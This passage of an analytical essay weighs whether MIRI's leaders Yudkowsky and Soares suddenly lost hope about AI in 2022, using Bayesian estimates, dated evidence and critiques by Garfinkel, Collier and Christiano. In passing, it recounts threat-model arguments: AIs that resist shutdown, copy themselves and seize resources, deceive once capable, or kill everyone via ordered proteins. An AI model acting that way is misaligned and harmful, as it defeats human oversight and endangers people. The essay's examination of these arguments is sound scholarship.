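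By the time of the profile he no longer wanted to give such figures. In the version reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, he complains that people trade probabilities of everybody dying as they once traded predicted dates for AGI, and tells them to "Stop making up these numbers". The reporter presents this as a change from when he confidently predicted the arrival of superhuman AI. He did make such predictions in messages from 1999, but he was already refusing to name dates in 2011 and 2016. His dislike of made-up numbers therefore predates 2022 and may explain much of why he published so few survival estimates before then. It can't explain why he spoke more mildly in those years, because in 2025 he avoided numbers and still said openly that everyone would die. Friends told the reporter that he seemed happier and less inclined to give up on humanity.

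### Money, reputation and memory

Fundraising seems an unlikely motive for the alarm in the April post, even though MIRI depends on donations. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* says that MIRI ran no fundraisers for six years because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and reached its lowest point, $5.4 million, in 2022. In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky said he was not quite sure what MIRI would do with another $50 million, a remark unlikely to attract donations. A financial motive is harder to rule out for the later statements. By the end of 2025, MIRI was trying to raise $6 million to warn people about superintelligence, and a message that the danger is lethal but preventable suits that purpose better than one that survival is unattainable.

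Reputation could also have influenced the accounts, because people who say they saw a disaster coming years ago seem more perceptive than people who have just noticed it. But Yudkowsky's own statements do little to help his reputation. He recalls odds of about 50%, which concedes that he once thought humanity's prospects were far better. He also admits that he held back, which invites supporters to ask what he was not telling them.

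The greater weakness is that these accounts rely on memory. The leaders were interviewed eight to ten years after the events of 2015, and they offer little evidence from the time to support their recollections. The only figure from before 2021 that Bensinger cites for either Soares or Yudkowsky is the one in the *Financial Times*, which is evidence of Soares's early pessimism. The size of Yudkowsky's fall depends on a single remembered number.

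## The recent evidence cited for greater pessimism

Besides their memories of 2015, Yudkowsky and Soares cited technical results, a failed research programme and the conduct of AI laboratories to explain their pessimism. Most of these developments have firm dates. Each could lower humanity's chance of survival by leaving less time before AGI, showing that alignment is harder than it looked, or making rival developers less likely to hold back together.

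### Simple systems that improve with scale

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the September 2021 chat, a guest asked how likely it was that AI would suddenly improve itself very fast. Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had argued in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. He said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a system needs in its architecture (the program's design, as distinct from its size) before it starts to generalise, and how fast such systems improve with more computing power.

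He did not explain why this was bad news, but there are two likely reasons. An AGI that needs only a simple design and many chips could arrive sooner than one that needs a dozen deep discoveries, which would take laboratories years to make. Anybody with enough money could also build it soon after the leading group, which would have fewer discoveries it could keep secret. Yudkowsky told his guests that he pictured the world ending with an AGI that grows more capable whenever somebody adds computers, when nobody has aligned it well enough to survive that. The surprise therefore affects the time left and the chance of coordination more than the difficulty of alignment.

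It also had a slightly hopeful side. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought very rapid progress would require an AI to rewrite its own code. By 2021 he could imagine developers reaching and passing the human level just by making systems bigger, which made it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at levels well short of superintelligence. Researchers might use that period to study it, though he added that it was not clear this helped.

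His examples of systems that improve with more computing power came from DeepMind. AlphaZero, the self-taught Go program, dates from December 2017. MuZero, from 2019, played just as well without being given the rules. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, easily won an international prediction competition in late 2020.

By Yudkowsky's own account, AlphaFold 2 should hardly have changed his mind. He had said in 2008 that a superintelligence would be able to solve protein folding, and some people had doubted it. He told his guests that this had been clear to any sensible person even then. He learned only that a system far below superintelligence could do it. In the list of lethalities, he mentions AlphaFold 2 only to mock those early critics.

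He did not think GPT-3, the text-predicting model that OpenAI released in 2020, improved in the same way. When a guest argued that no amount of computing power would make GPT dangerous, he replied that he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero, "[p]recisely because GPT-3 doesn't scale." Larger versions of GPT were already much better than smaller ones, so he probably meant that GPT-3 could not use extra computing power to improve an answer, whereas AlphaZero can use it to examine more moves before choosing one.

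This prediction has turned out partly wrong. The leading general AI systems of 2026 are still language models, like GPT-3, but their developers have added two features of the game-playing programs, training by trial and error and using extra computing power to reason at length before answering. The prediction matters to the dispute about 2022 because it shows that Yudkowsky did not regard GPT-3, the most famous AI model of 2021, as the most likely route to AGI, so he did not reach his pessimism by extrapolating from it. In the June post, he uses GPT-3 to make a point about difficulty, as an example of a system whose thinking nobody understands.

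Soares described his own change of mind about timing more fully. The transcript of the chat opens with an extract from his review of Carlsmith's report that explains his 85% chance of AGI by 2070. He recalled that fifteen years earlier, people thought AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or help programmers, and said that computers had since overcome almost all of those barriers. He had also tried to adjust his expectations until progress was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower, and this led him to expect a lot of rapid progress.

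His review implies a survival probability of about 10% if AGI arrives by 2070. If we again assume 50% for a later arrival, raising the chance of AGI by 2070 from 50% to 85% would lower the overall probability of survival from about 30% to 16%, or by 1.2 bits in log-odds. Even a large change in his timelines would therefore explain only a modest part of a fall to near zero.

### The research programme that failed

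The best-documented disappointment was MIRI's own. MIRI called 2017 "a big transitional year" because it took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. It could afford them because cryptocurrency donors and Open Philanthropy made large gifts that year, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the new programme as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". MIRI wanted a way to build capable systems that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors. It also tried to identify parts of thinking that could be made very transparent, and experimented with specific alignment problems.

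In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so researchers kept most results inside the organisation unless it decided to release them. It feared that some findings could be misused, for instance to build AGI sooner. MIRI warned that its published work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell from it how close the research came to succeeding.

At the end of 2019, MIRI thought it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that progress had been slower than expected and that MIRI was scaling the work back. In a fuller update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

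Soares attributed part of the loss of hope to the slow pace of research. He argued that alignment research has a deadline, so researchers should drop a project that is moving too slowly even if it might eventually succeed. A programme that needs another forty years is promising if AGI is sixty years away but useless if it is twenty years away. A researcher who comes to expect AGI sooner will therefore lose hope in slow projects even if the research is going no worse than expected. Some of the disappointment of December 2020 may have come from the surprise about capabilities, so it would be a mistake to count both in full as separate evidence.

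MIRI had not given up. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or explored new ideas. Soares still had some hope in the theory behind the work. MIRI said it might commit to a new approach if it found one with "a real chance of ensuring positive outcomes from AGI". That is more hopeful than calling survival "unattainable", though MIRI was also writing for its donors. But it also said its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most other people's proposals, so that part of their pessimism predated the failure.

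### What a failed attempt is worth

A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard, because attempts fail more often on hard problems. Its strength depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the problem was manageable. Suppose that alignment is either manageable in the time available or hopeless, and that a project has a chance *a* of solving it in the manageable case and no chance in the hopeless one. If the project fails, the odds that alignment is manageable fall by:

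log₂(1 / (1 − a)) bits

| Chance of success if alignment is manageable | Fall if the project fails | A 50% belief that alignment is manageable becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 47% |
| 25% | 0.4 bits | 43% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 33% |
| 90% | 3.3 bits | 9% |

MIRI's programme probably belongs near the top of the table. A small organisation was trying to replace the foundations of a whole technology, and Soares writes that they had reasons to hope "despite the obvious difficulties". If each such attempt had a 10% chance of success, lowering a 50% belief to 1% would take 44 independent failures. Even with a 50% chance each, it would take seven.

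Paul Christiano raised a similar objection in his June 2022 reply to the list of lethalities. He thought Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment was so difficult came largely from his own experience of working on it, whereas society had put very little effort into the problem. He argued that MIRI would probably make little progress on most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. He did not consider MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that lets people shut it down to be much evidence that such an AI is unworkable. He concluded that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, though it might well be very hard.

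The small size of the effort supports Christiano. MIRI's annual spending peaked at $7.7 million, and this programme was only part of its work. Soares's uncertainty about the cause of the failure also supports Christiano, because a failure of execution would reveal little about the problem itself. Yudkowsky could answer that MIRI was not alone in failing. In the chat he praised Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, for further formalising the shutdown problem, and said that as far as he knew it was "still resisting all attempts at solution". But only a handful of people had worked on the shutdown problem as well.

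The failure could still have lowered MIRI's leaders' estimates more than the table suggests, because they had so little hope in anyone else. For example, a researcher might give humanity a 20% chance of survival, with 12 points from MIRI's programme and 8 from everything else. If the programme fails, her estimate falls to about 9% (8 out of the remaining 88), a loss of 1.3 bits. The estimate of someone who had placed only one of the 20 points in MIRI's programme would barely change. Christiano's objection is therefore stronger as an argument that MIRI's failure should not make other people pessimistic than as an argument that it could not have affected Yudkowsky and Soares.

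### The laboratories and the field

Yudkowsky later traced much of his lost hope to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. Keeping a result inside a laboratory uses up little of that time, announcing it uses up more, and releasing the method, the code and the finished model uses up still more. Each step also earns the researcher more prestige, so people have a personal incentive to use up everybody's time. He said the idea of "open AI" still sounded to him like the worst possible strategy, and that many of the people at OpenAI who understood the problem had left. He was apparently thinking of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

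New laboratories also make coordination harder, since each is another group that has to hold back. Yudkowsky predicted that even if the first three groups able to build an AGI refrained from making it dangerously powerful, the fourth would go ahead. If each group independently had a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them would refrain would be 59% for five groups and 35% for ten. Laboratories' decisions are not independent, and one government could restrain several laboratories at once, but the chance that all refrain still tends to fall as the number of groups grows.

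By the time of the chat, however, Yudkowsky no longer expected even good cooperation to save anyone, so worse cooperation could not have lowered his estimate of the chance of survival much. The founding of OpenAI could have affected that estimate more in 2015, if he still thought a careful leading group had a reasonable chance of aligning its system.

He was just as harsh about alignment research. With a few exceptions, he saw "a vast desert" of work that was "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He blamed researchers' preference for safe, publishable projects, as he did again in the list of lethalities. He thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong but valued him for having any, and said that with ten more people like Christiano "something might go right". That comment suggests he hadn't quite ruled out success in September 2021.

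A guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that the guest probably expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier, and that they did not necessarily disagree about the value of small steps. That is reasonable, but it means his verdict on the field depends on his views about timelines and difficulty and is not a separate reason for pessimism. Somebody who expects AGI in fifty years and thinks alignment is moderately hard could find useful groundwork in papers that seem a waste of effort to somebody who expects it in ten and thinks alignment is very hard.

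For Soares, neglect of the problem seems to have mattered more than its difficulty. A comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes a passage, apparently by him, about having to master general intelligence before spending much time working with AGIs. The author says his hope is undermined because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits" and most people will probably not see the need until it is too late. He says the difficulty alone is not enough to undermine it. The commenter suggests that an alignment breakthrough might surprise Soares less than Yudkowsky, and adds that some others at MIRI are much more optimistic than Soares.

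### The dates of the evidence

Neither 2022 post cites an event from 2022. In the June post, the AI systems that Yudkowsky uses as evidence date from 2020 or earlier. He also mentions GPT-4, but only as an imagined future system, since OpenAI did not release it until 2023.

That spring's model releases also fit the timing badly. Google announced its language model PaLM on 4 April and OpenAI its image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April, both after the Death with Dignity post. DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, on 12 May, early enough to appear in the list of lethalities, but Yudkowsky does not mention it there. He may have seen other results privately, but if one had just sharply lowered his estimate of humanity's chances, he would probably have at least hinted at it.

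| Development | Date | Cited by | Part of the estimate it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI | December 2015 | Yudkowsky | Coordination and time left |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Yudkowsky | Time left, and speed beyond the human level |
| MuZero | 2019 | Yudkowsky | Time left |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Yudkowsky | Difficulty, because nobody can read its reasoning |
| AlphaFold 2 | Late 2020 | Yudkowsky | Very little, because he expected it to be possible |
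| Failure of MIRI's programme | Announced December 2020 | Soares, for both | Difficulty relative to the time left |
| Fall of old barriers to AGI | About 2006–2021 | Soares | Time left |
| Weakness of alignment research | No single date | Both | Chance of a solution in time |

### Whether these events justify near-zero odds

A fall in the probability of survival from 50% to 1% takes 6.6 bits of evidence, and no single development in the table comes close to providing that much. Seven independent developments, each twice as likely in a doomed world as in one that survives, would be enough, but these are far from independent. If AGI needs only a simple design and a lot of computing power, that helps explain why old barriers fell quickly, why new laboratories could catch up, and why MIRI's research was too slow.

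It seems more reasonable to count the table as three or four separate pieces of evidence worth about one bit each. That would lower an estimate of 50% to between 6% and 11%, which is a serious loss of hope but leaves 2.6 to 3.6 bits unexplained. Those bits might come from a change of mind about an argument, such as deciding that a whole class of alignment methods could not work, or from private research results, which the confidentiality policy would have hidden. The strengths are guesses, and somebody who already shared Yudkowsky's picture of a single critical try might consider some of the events much stronger evidence. But a reader who began at 50% and knew only about the public events would have little reason to end up near zero.

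Someone who already put the chance of survival near zero could have cited most of the same events. In the June post, Yudkowsky uses AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 to illustrate claims he had long believed, and he presents his main arguments as independent of recent news. A long-standing pessimist would also complain about laboratories and researchers, because their behaviour explains why nobody is solving the problem.

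The expressions of surprise are harder to reconcile with an estimate that never moved. Yudkowsky called the simplicity of general systems a surprise, and MIRI told its supporters that it had expected more concrete progress. These statements suggest real updates, but someone who already had very little hope could still have lost some of it. Three or four bits of bad news would bring an estimate that started at about 7% to 14% down to 1%. On this rough count, the events after 2015 fit a fall from an already low estimate better than a fall from even odds.

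## Whether the arguments in the list were new

The events of 2015 to 2021 explain only part of Yudkowsky's pessimism. Most of the list of lethalities consists of general arguments, which could explain the rest if they were new to him. If he had known them for years, they could explain a late loss of hope only if he had come to take them more seriously.

### Eight arguments and their dates

The oldest argument is in item 15, where Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to grow so suddenly that many safety measures fail at about the same time. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the underlying idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he proposed that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

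Item 2 gives the example of an AI that kills everyone with microscopic machines made from mail-order proteins. Part of this example dates from the years when Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology more than AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes an essay he last revised in 1999, in which he points out that laboratories can already turn any DNA sequence into a protein, so people with a time machine could fetch the design of a protein that would give them nanotechnology overnight. They lacked only the design, which a superintelligence supplies in later versions. In the chapter Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008), an AI emails the DNA sequences to laboratories and finds someone to mix the resulting proteins.

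The third argument is that safety methods that work on a weak AI can fail on a strong one. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, rejected any method that relied on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method might work well at first but would "fail utterly in the long term". He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. He applies similar reasoning to training in items 10 to 14 of the list, and adds that some problems, such as deliberate deception, may not appear until a system is too capable to correct.

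Item 3 is the need to succeed on the first critical try. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point in a 2002 paper on existential risks, arguing that humanity cannot manage them by trial and error because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

Steve Omohundro, later a guest in the September 2021 chat, wrote a well-known early account of convergent instrumental goals. Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous because it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

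Item 23 is also based on an AI's resistance to being turned off. It concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In a paper presented in early 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues described how hard it is to design a corrigible agent. They examined a scheme that makes an AI indifferent to whether people press its off switch and found that such an AI would have no reason to keep the switch working.

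The last two arguments are about systems that developers train instead of writing by hand. One is that nobody can read a network's aims from its numbers (item 25). Yudkowsky made a similar objection in the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter, where he called neural networks opaque and said their inventors had not been thinking about the long-term safety of AI. The other is inner misalignment (item 16), in which training leaves a system with a different goal from the one it rewarded. Yudkowsky had made this point about human evolution by 2007, and an Arbital page applied it to AI training in about 2016. In 2019, Evan Hubinger, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and three other researchers published a detailed analysis of it.

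| Argument | Item | Early statement | Year | Depends on gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gains in capability | 15 | Good | 1965 | No |
| From ordered proteins to nanotechnology | 2 | Yudkowsky's essay, without an AI as the killer | 1999 | No |
| Methods that work on a weak AI fail on a strong one | 10–14 | Yudkowsky | 2001 | No, though item 10 applies it to training |
| The first critical try | 3 | Bostrom, on existential risks in general | 2002 | No |
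| Nobody can read a network's aims | 25 | Yudkowsky, on neural networks | 2006 | Yes |
| Convergent instrumental goals | −3 | Omohundro | 2008 | No |
| Difficulty of corrigibility | 23 | Omohundro on resistance; Soares and colleagues on the failed design | 2008; 2015 | No |
| Inner misalignment | 16 | Arbital; Yudkowsky on evolution | About 2016; 2007 | Yes |

Six of the eight arguments would apply to an AI of any design. The other two depend on gradient descent or a similar training method, but one of them predates the rise of deep learning, which began in 2012 when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By then, people at or close to MIRI had published the core of seven of the eight arguments, and only inner misalignment took its full form later.

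Each argument in the table is at least as old as the year listed, but an earlier text may exist. The table covers only the central arguments, which makes the list look older than it would if every detail were included. But the wording of the other items also suggests that the arguments are old. Yudkowsky names gradient descent in only four of the 43 items (14, 15, 21 and 22), and in three of those he compares it with natural selection. Other items rely on it without naming it, such as item 17, where he argues that developers can reward outward behaviour but have no general method for giving a system particular inner aims.

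### Yudkowsky on the age of his arguments

Yudkowsky presents the material as old. In item 39 he writes that he "figured this stuff out using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to argue him into it. In item 41 he writes that he entered "this death game" twenty-one years earlier, that other effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) noticed it seven years earlier, and that the general public began to notice it two years earlier, which gives 2001, 2015 and 2020. He also says he was busy with other things for five years, which implies that he could have written much of the list in about 2017.

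These dates show when the arguments appeared, not how likely Yudkowsky thought doom was at the time. In 2001 he knew the future of humanity was at stake, but he also expected to do something about it.

He is harsh about why nobody else had written the list. He thinks few people can notice lethal problems without being prompted, and he doesn't know how to teach that ability. He allows that somebody may have known all of it but been unable to write it up clearly, though he isn't hopeful that anyone did.

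Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody else had written the list is fair only if it is about the whole list, since Good, Bostrom, Omohundro and Hubinger had all published important parts of it. In the discussion of the post, a reader gave a simpler explanation for why others had not written it. Many alignment researchers expect AI to advance gradually, with several competing projects and smaller disasters that give warning before a fatal one, so they would not have written a list they did not believe.

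Another reader admitted to keeping quiet about the drastic "pivotal acts" that Yudkowsky considers necessary. This person feared giving "the Bad Guys" ideas and assumed that better-qualified people were already considering the subject in private. This is slight evidence that people interested in AI risk withheld their thoughts, although this reader withheld an idea about strategy, not a survival estimate.

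### Old arguments, new weight

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is the best evidence that someone can know many of these arguments and still be hopeful. It warns that AI could quickly pass the human level by an enormous margin. It also describes an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, and converts the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. The example combines a badly specified goal with the drive to acquire resources, and it would fit in the list of lethalities.

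But in 2001 he attributed the example to an imagined sceptic and called stories of this kind "mostly anthropomorphic". He answered that people recognise the outcome as unfriendly because of complicated mental machinery, and that if designers could build an AI that fully understood that machinery, "there may be no need for design compromises". In 2022 he described much the same danger, but by then he considered this kind of understanding far out of reach on a first attempt.

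A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that humanity survives only if developers overcome five separate obstacles, and that somebody gives them the same chance *c* of overcoming each one, whatever happens with the others. The survival probability is then:

c⁵

If people must overcome five independent obstacles to survive, and have an 87% chance of overcoming each, their chance of survival is about 50%. If the chance for each obstacle is 40%, their chance of survival is about 1%. Two people, or one person at two different times, could therefore list the same five obstacles and give odds of survival that differ by 6.6 bits. Real obstacles are not independent, and survival does not divide neatly into five steps, but any list of difficulties that leaves out how likely people are to overcome them is still compatible with very different estimates.

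Item 24 may record this kind of change. Yudkowsky describes two basic approaches to alignment. One is to build an AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection, and trust it to run the future without further correction. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which does not share all human values but lets people stop it. He calls the first unworkable because human values are too complicated to get right on the first try. He considers the second slightly better but "still lethally unworkable", because letting people interfere conflicts with almost any goal.

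Yudkowsky and his colleagues had once placed some hope in each of the two approaches. The approach he was optimistic about in 2001 resembles the first, and he developed it further in a 2004 proposal. MIRI's late 2017 strategy statement relied on a limited AGI under human direction, which is closer to the second. Someone who gives up on both can lose nearly all hope without discovering any new danger. This could explain some of the fall in hope that public events after 2015 do not. However, Yudkowsky doesn't say in the list when he gave up on either approach, or how much hope he had in them.

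The age of the arguments therefore shows that he did not discover the case for doom shortly before June 2022. Even "disclosure" is too strong a word for most of his reasons, since a determined reader could have found them years earlier. But the arguments' age is only weak evidence about how likely he thought doom was, because he did not say in those earlier texts how likely people were to solve the problems he described.

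### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Two weeks after the list appeared, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argues that Yudkowsky has repeatedly made dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. Besides the nanotechnology forecast and the 2008 debate with Hanson, Garfinkel cites Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He also cites the promotional text for Flare, a programming language that the Singularity Institute sponsored for building this AI, which promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve.

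His criticism of the arguments themselves is more relevant here. He thinks the case for doom in the early 2010s had large gaps and did not justify even the 50% that Yudkowsky recalls. Presentations of the case often rested on a sudden leap in AI capability, which many researchers have since come to doubt. He adds that the importance of computing power and data in modern AI fits Hanson's side of the debate better than Yudkowsky's. He accepts that Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003, but says Yudkowsky did so because it neglected alignment, not because its forecasts were overconfident.

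Garfinkel said that his examples were cherry-picked and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He later conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. He also said he might drop one example, about an argument from the mathematics of rational choice, after commenters suggested a more charitable reading. He stood by his charge that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and confident predictions.

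Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in September 2021, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but objected to the essay's conclusion. He thought that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that people who never make large claims look reliable only because there is so little to check. Garfinkel answered that being original is different from giving accurate probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Garfinkel's argument is stronger on the question of Yudkowsky's odds, because somebody can be the first to notice a danger and still be badly wrong about its size.

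Garfinkel contrasts Yudkowsky's past estimate of about 50% with a present one of virtually 100%, so he assumes that Yudkowsky updated. If Garfinkel is right that the evidence had weakened the case for a sudden leap, Yudkowsky updated in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky thought the evidence had favoured him, so the two would disagree about which way the estimate should have moved.

### Collier on a conclusion that survived deep learning

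The claim that Yudkowsky does not update at all comes from *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's 2025 review of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Collier argues that the two still hold the view that MIRI formed mostly between 2005 and 2008. At that time, Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI by hand and doubted that neural networks would lead anywhere, a doubt he has since admitted was a mistake. The book is about neural networks, yet Collier writes that the two men "come to the exact same conclusions they always have".

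Her best example is the claim that an AI would have strange, inhuman values, which Yudkowsky kept even though his premise about how AI would be built changed to something like its opposite. In the book, he and Soares support the claim by observing that developers grow AI systems through training rather than crafting them, so nobody can put the right values in by hand. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that developers would craft the AI, but he already expected inhuman values because he thought its values would shift drastically while it rapidly improved itself.

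Collier anticipates the reply that superintelligence is dangerous whatever its design, and asks why so much of the book is then about the design of current systems. She calls its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because it relies on facts about modern AI when these help and on pure reasoning when they do not. She mentions two facts that might count against the thesis. Developers train the most capable systems on human writing, which is full of human values, and when such systems have misbehaved, their motives have been fairly easy to understand. She also thinks the argument about a single critical try depends on a sudden leap in capability, since gradual progress would give people several chances to learn. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on such a leap, and she disagrees.

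When a critic quoted her review in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien replied, speaking for himself and warning that he could not represent Yudkowsky with authority. By his account, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI, and the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". Sabien said that an AI capable enough to end wars or greatly extend human life would be very hard to make safe under any design, because far more of the possible systems with those abilities would be indifferent to people than would care about them. He compared this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program so much stronger than any human that anyone can predict it will win without being able to predict its moves.

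Another participant objected that the book claims powerful AI will almost certainly kill everyone, while Sabien was defending only the weaker claim that it will be hard to make safe. The critic argued that such an AI might bargain with people or have no goals of its own, and that ruling out these possibilities requires details about how real systems work. Sabien denied that the two claims conflicted, and said that MIRI's predictions about deception and badly learned goals were already coming true.

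Sabien's reply works well for one part of MIRI's view. If the danger comes from a system's abilities together with its indifference to people, it doesn't matter much whether programmers wrote the system or trained it. But he also said that deep learning "makes it worse", because developers understand a trained system less than one they designed. If so, the design does matter for humanity's chances, and MIRI's estimate should have changed as people learned which design would win. Let *g* be the chance that developers grow the first AGI through training. Then:

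survival probability = g × (survival if grown) + (1 − g) × (survival if crafted)

Suppose someone in 2008 gave humanity a 20% chance of survival with a crafted AGI and a 2% chance with a grown one, and thought each kind equally likely. Her overall estimate would be 11%. Once she became sure that AGI would be grown, it would fall to 2%, a loss of 2.6 bits. These figures are invented, but anyone who accepts Sabien's second point must accept some such fall. If a grown AGI is no worse than a crafted one, then Collier is right that the book should not use the fact that AGI is grown as evidence.

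MIRI spent money looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which suggests that at least some people there thought other methods offered better odds.

### Too fixed or too changeable?

Collier's charge that nothing can change Yudkowsky's mind conflicts with the complaint that MIRI's leaders changed their minds suddenly in 2022. If Yudkowsky did abandon a moderate view that spring, his beliefs are not as fixed as Collier thinks.

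Both complaints contain some truth because they are about different beliefs. Collier mainly describes the conditional claim that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which Yudkowsky's 2008 bet already reflected. The complaint about 2022 concerns humanity's overall chances, which someone can come to see as worse without changing their mind about the conditional claim. Similarly, a doctor may believe for twenty years that a disease is fatal without treatment, and gradually lose hope as treatments fail.

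Collier blurs this difference when she ends her summary of the early view with the claim that humanity's only hope is not to build a superintelligence. That was not MIRI's position between 2005 and 2008. MIRI describes its main work from 2000 until about 2022 as technical research intended to let people build such machines safely. Its view of the danger barely changed after 2008, but it eventually gave up on that research as the solution.

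## How readers understood the posts

Whether the April post looked like a change of mind depended on what a reader already thought MIRI believed. Yudkowsky had published no survival estimate for years, so people outside MIRI relied on conversations, its gloomy reputation and guesses about its staff.

### What outsiders thought before 2022

In an interview, Rohin Shah, who later debated Yudkowsky, gave AI systems a 90% chance of being safe without additional intervention, one of the few recorded guesses. Bergal (2019) described the interview in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* and called this figure unusually large. A reader objected that few safety researchers had published a figure to compare it with. Bergal replied that the comparison was a personal impression from conversations, largely with worried people in the San Francisco Bay Area.

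Shah's guess about MIRI appears in the comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. He had raised his own estimate of the risk from about 5% to about 9%, and someone remarked that people might have to stop citing him as an optimist. He answered that he "wouldn't be surprised if the median number from MIRI researchers was around 50%", and that people who called him an optimist had similar beliefs. The commenters also discuss Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020, so Shah made the guess at least several months after the interview.

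Shah's own numbers covered only the risk that AI systems pursue goals that are not ours, and he presumably meant the same risk when he spoke of MIRI. He was also making a rough guess at the typical researcher's figure, not at Yudkowsky's or Soares's. Another participant was already disputing this moderate picture of MIRI, quoting Muehlhauser's 2015 range and Yudkowsky's "pretty shocked" remark to Caplan, both of which had been public for years.

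In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* (2021), people tried to guess the results of Bensinger's survey. One forecaster expected a mean of about 50% at MIRI. MIRI respondents' actual answers to the second question had a median of 70% and a mean of about 80%. If the forecasters and respondents had roughly the same event in mind, this forecaster was too hopeful about the mean by about 2 bits of log odds, and Shah, another forecaster, was too hopeful about the median by about 1.2 bits.

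These are modest errors, and people inside MIRI were not much better informed. In a comment apparently written before the survey, Bensinger said he did not know his colleagues' current probabilities, though he thought of them as more pessimistic than people elsewhere. The guesses became misleading when readers applied them to MIRI's leaders. A reader who assumed that Yudkowsky was a typical MIRI researcher, and that the typical figure was 50%, would have inferred a fall of 6.6 bits in April 2022 even if his estimate had not moved for years. The assumed 50% matches the figure Yudkowsky recalled from an earlier period only by coincidence, because Shah was describing other people in 2020 or later.

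MIRI had also been quiet during the years when its leaders say they were losing hope. A former employee who left before the coronavirus pandemic said that MIRI focused roughly on communication until about 2013, on both communication and research until 2016, on research from 2017 to 2020, and on communication again from 2021. Readers who followed MIRI mainly through its public writing could easily have had a view of it that was five years out of date.

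### "New" and "strategy"

The word "new" in the April post's title describes the strategy, but many readers thought the despair behind it was new too. TIME's 2023 profile of Yudkowsky says that in 2022 he "admitted defeat" and announced that MIRI was changing its mission, "estimating the chances of human survival to be 0%". Anyone who knew only this account would conclude that he had lost hope in spring 2022.

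A team that already expected to lose might adopt a new way of motivating itself, which is closer to what the post proposes than a change of strategy prompted by a new view of its chances. Inferring a change of mind is still natural, since organisations often change strategy for that reason. In the comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger was himself puzzled by the word "strategy". He pointed out that neither a belief that doom is likely nor a mental framing is a strategy.

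The profile also says that by 2023 Yudkowsky was slightly more optimistic and gave a 99% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. His estimate may have hardly changed from the 0% chance of survival reported the year before, because a 0% that came from rounding and a 1% chance can describe almost the same estimate.

### Yudkowsky's view taken for MIRI's policy

Because the title names MIRI as the announcer, some readers treated the post as an official decision. One asked, "completely seriously", how people on LessWrong could help now that MIRI had changed to the Death with Dignity strategy. Another strongly downvoted the post and complained that it contained almost nothing about what MIRI would do differently. Four people connected with MIRI, including Bensinger and a board member, had already commented, but this critic thought none of them had clarified whether Yudkowsky was describing MIRI's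 plans. The critic wanted a statement from Soares and Bourgon, independent of Yudkowsky's recent writing. A more amused reader suggested that an accurate headline would have Yudkowsky announcing a new MIRI strategy on MIRI's behalf.

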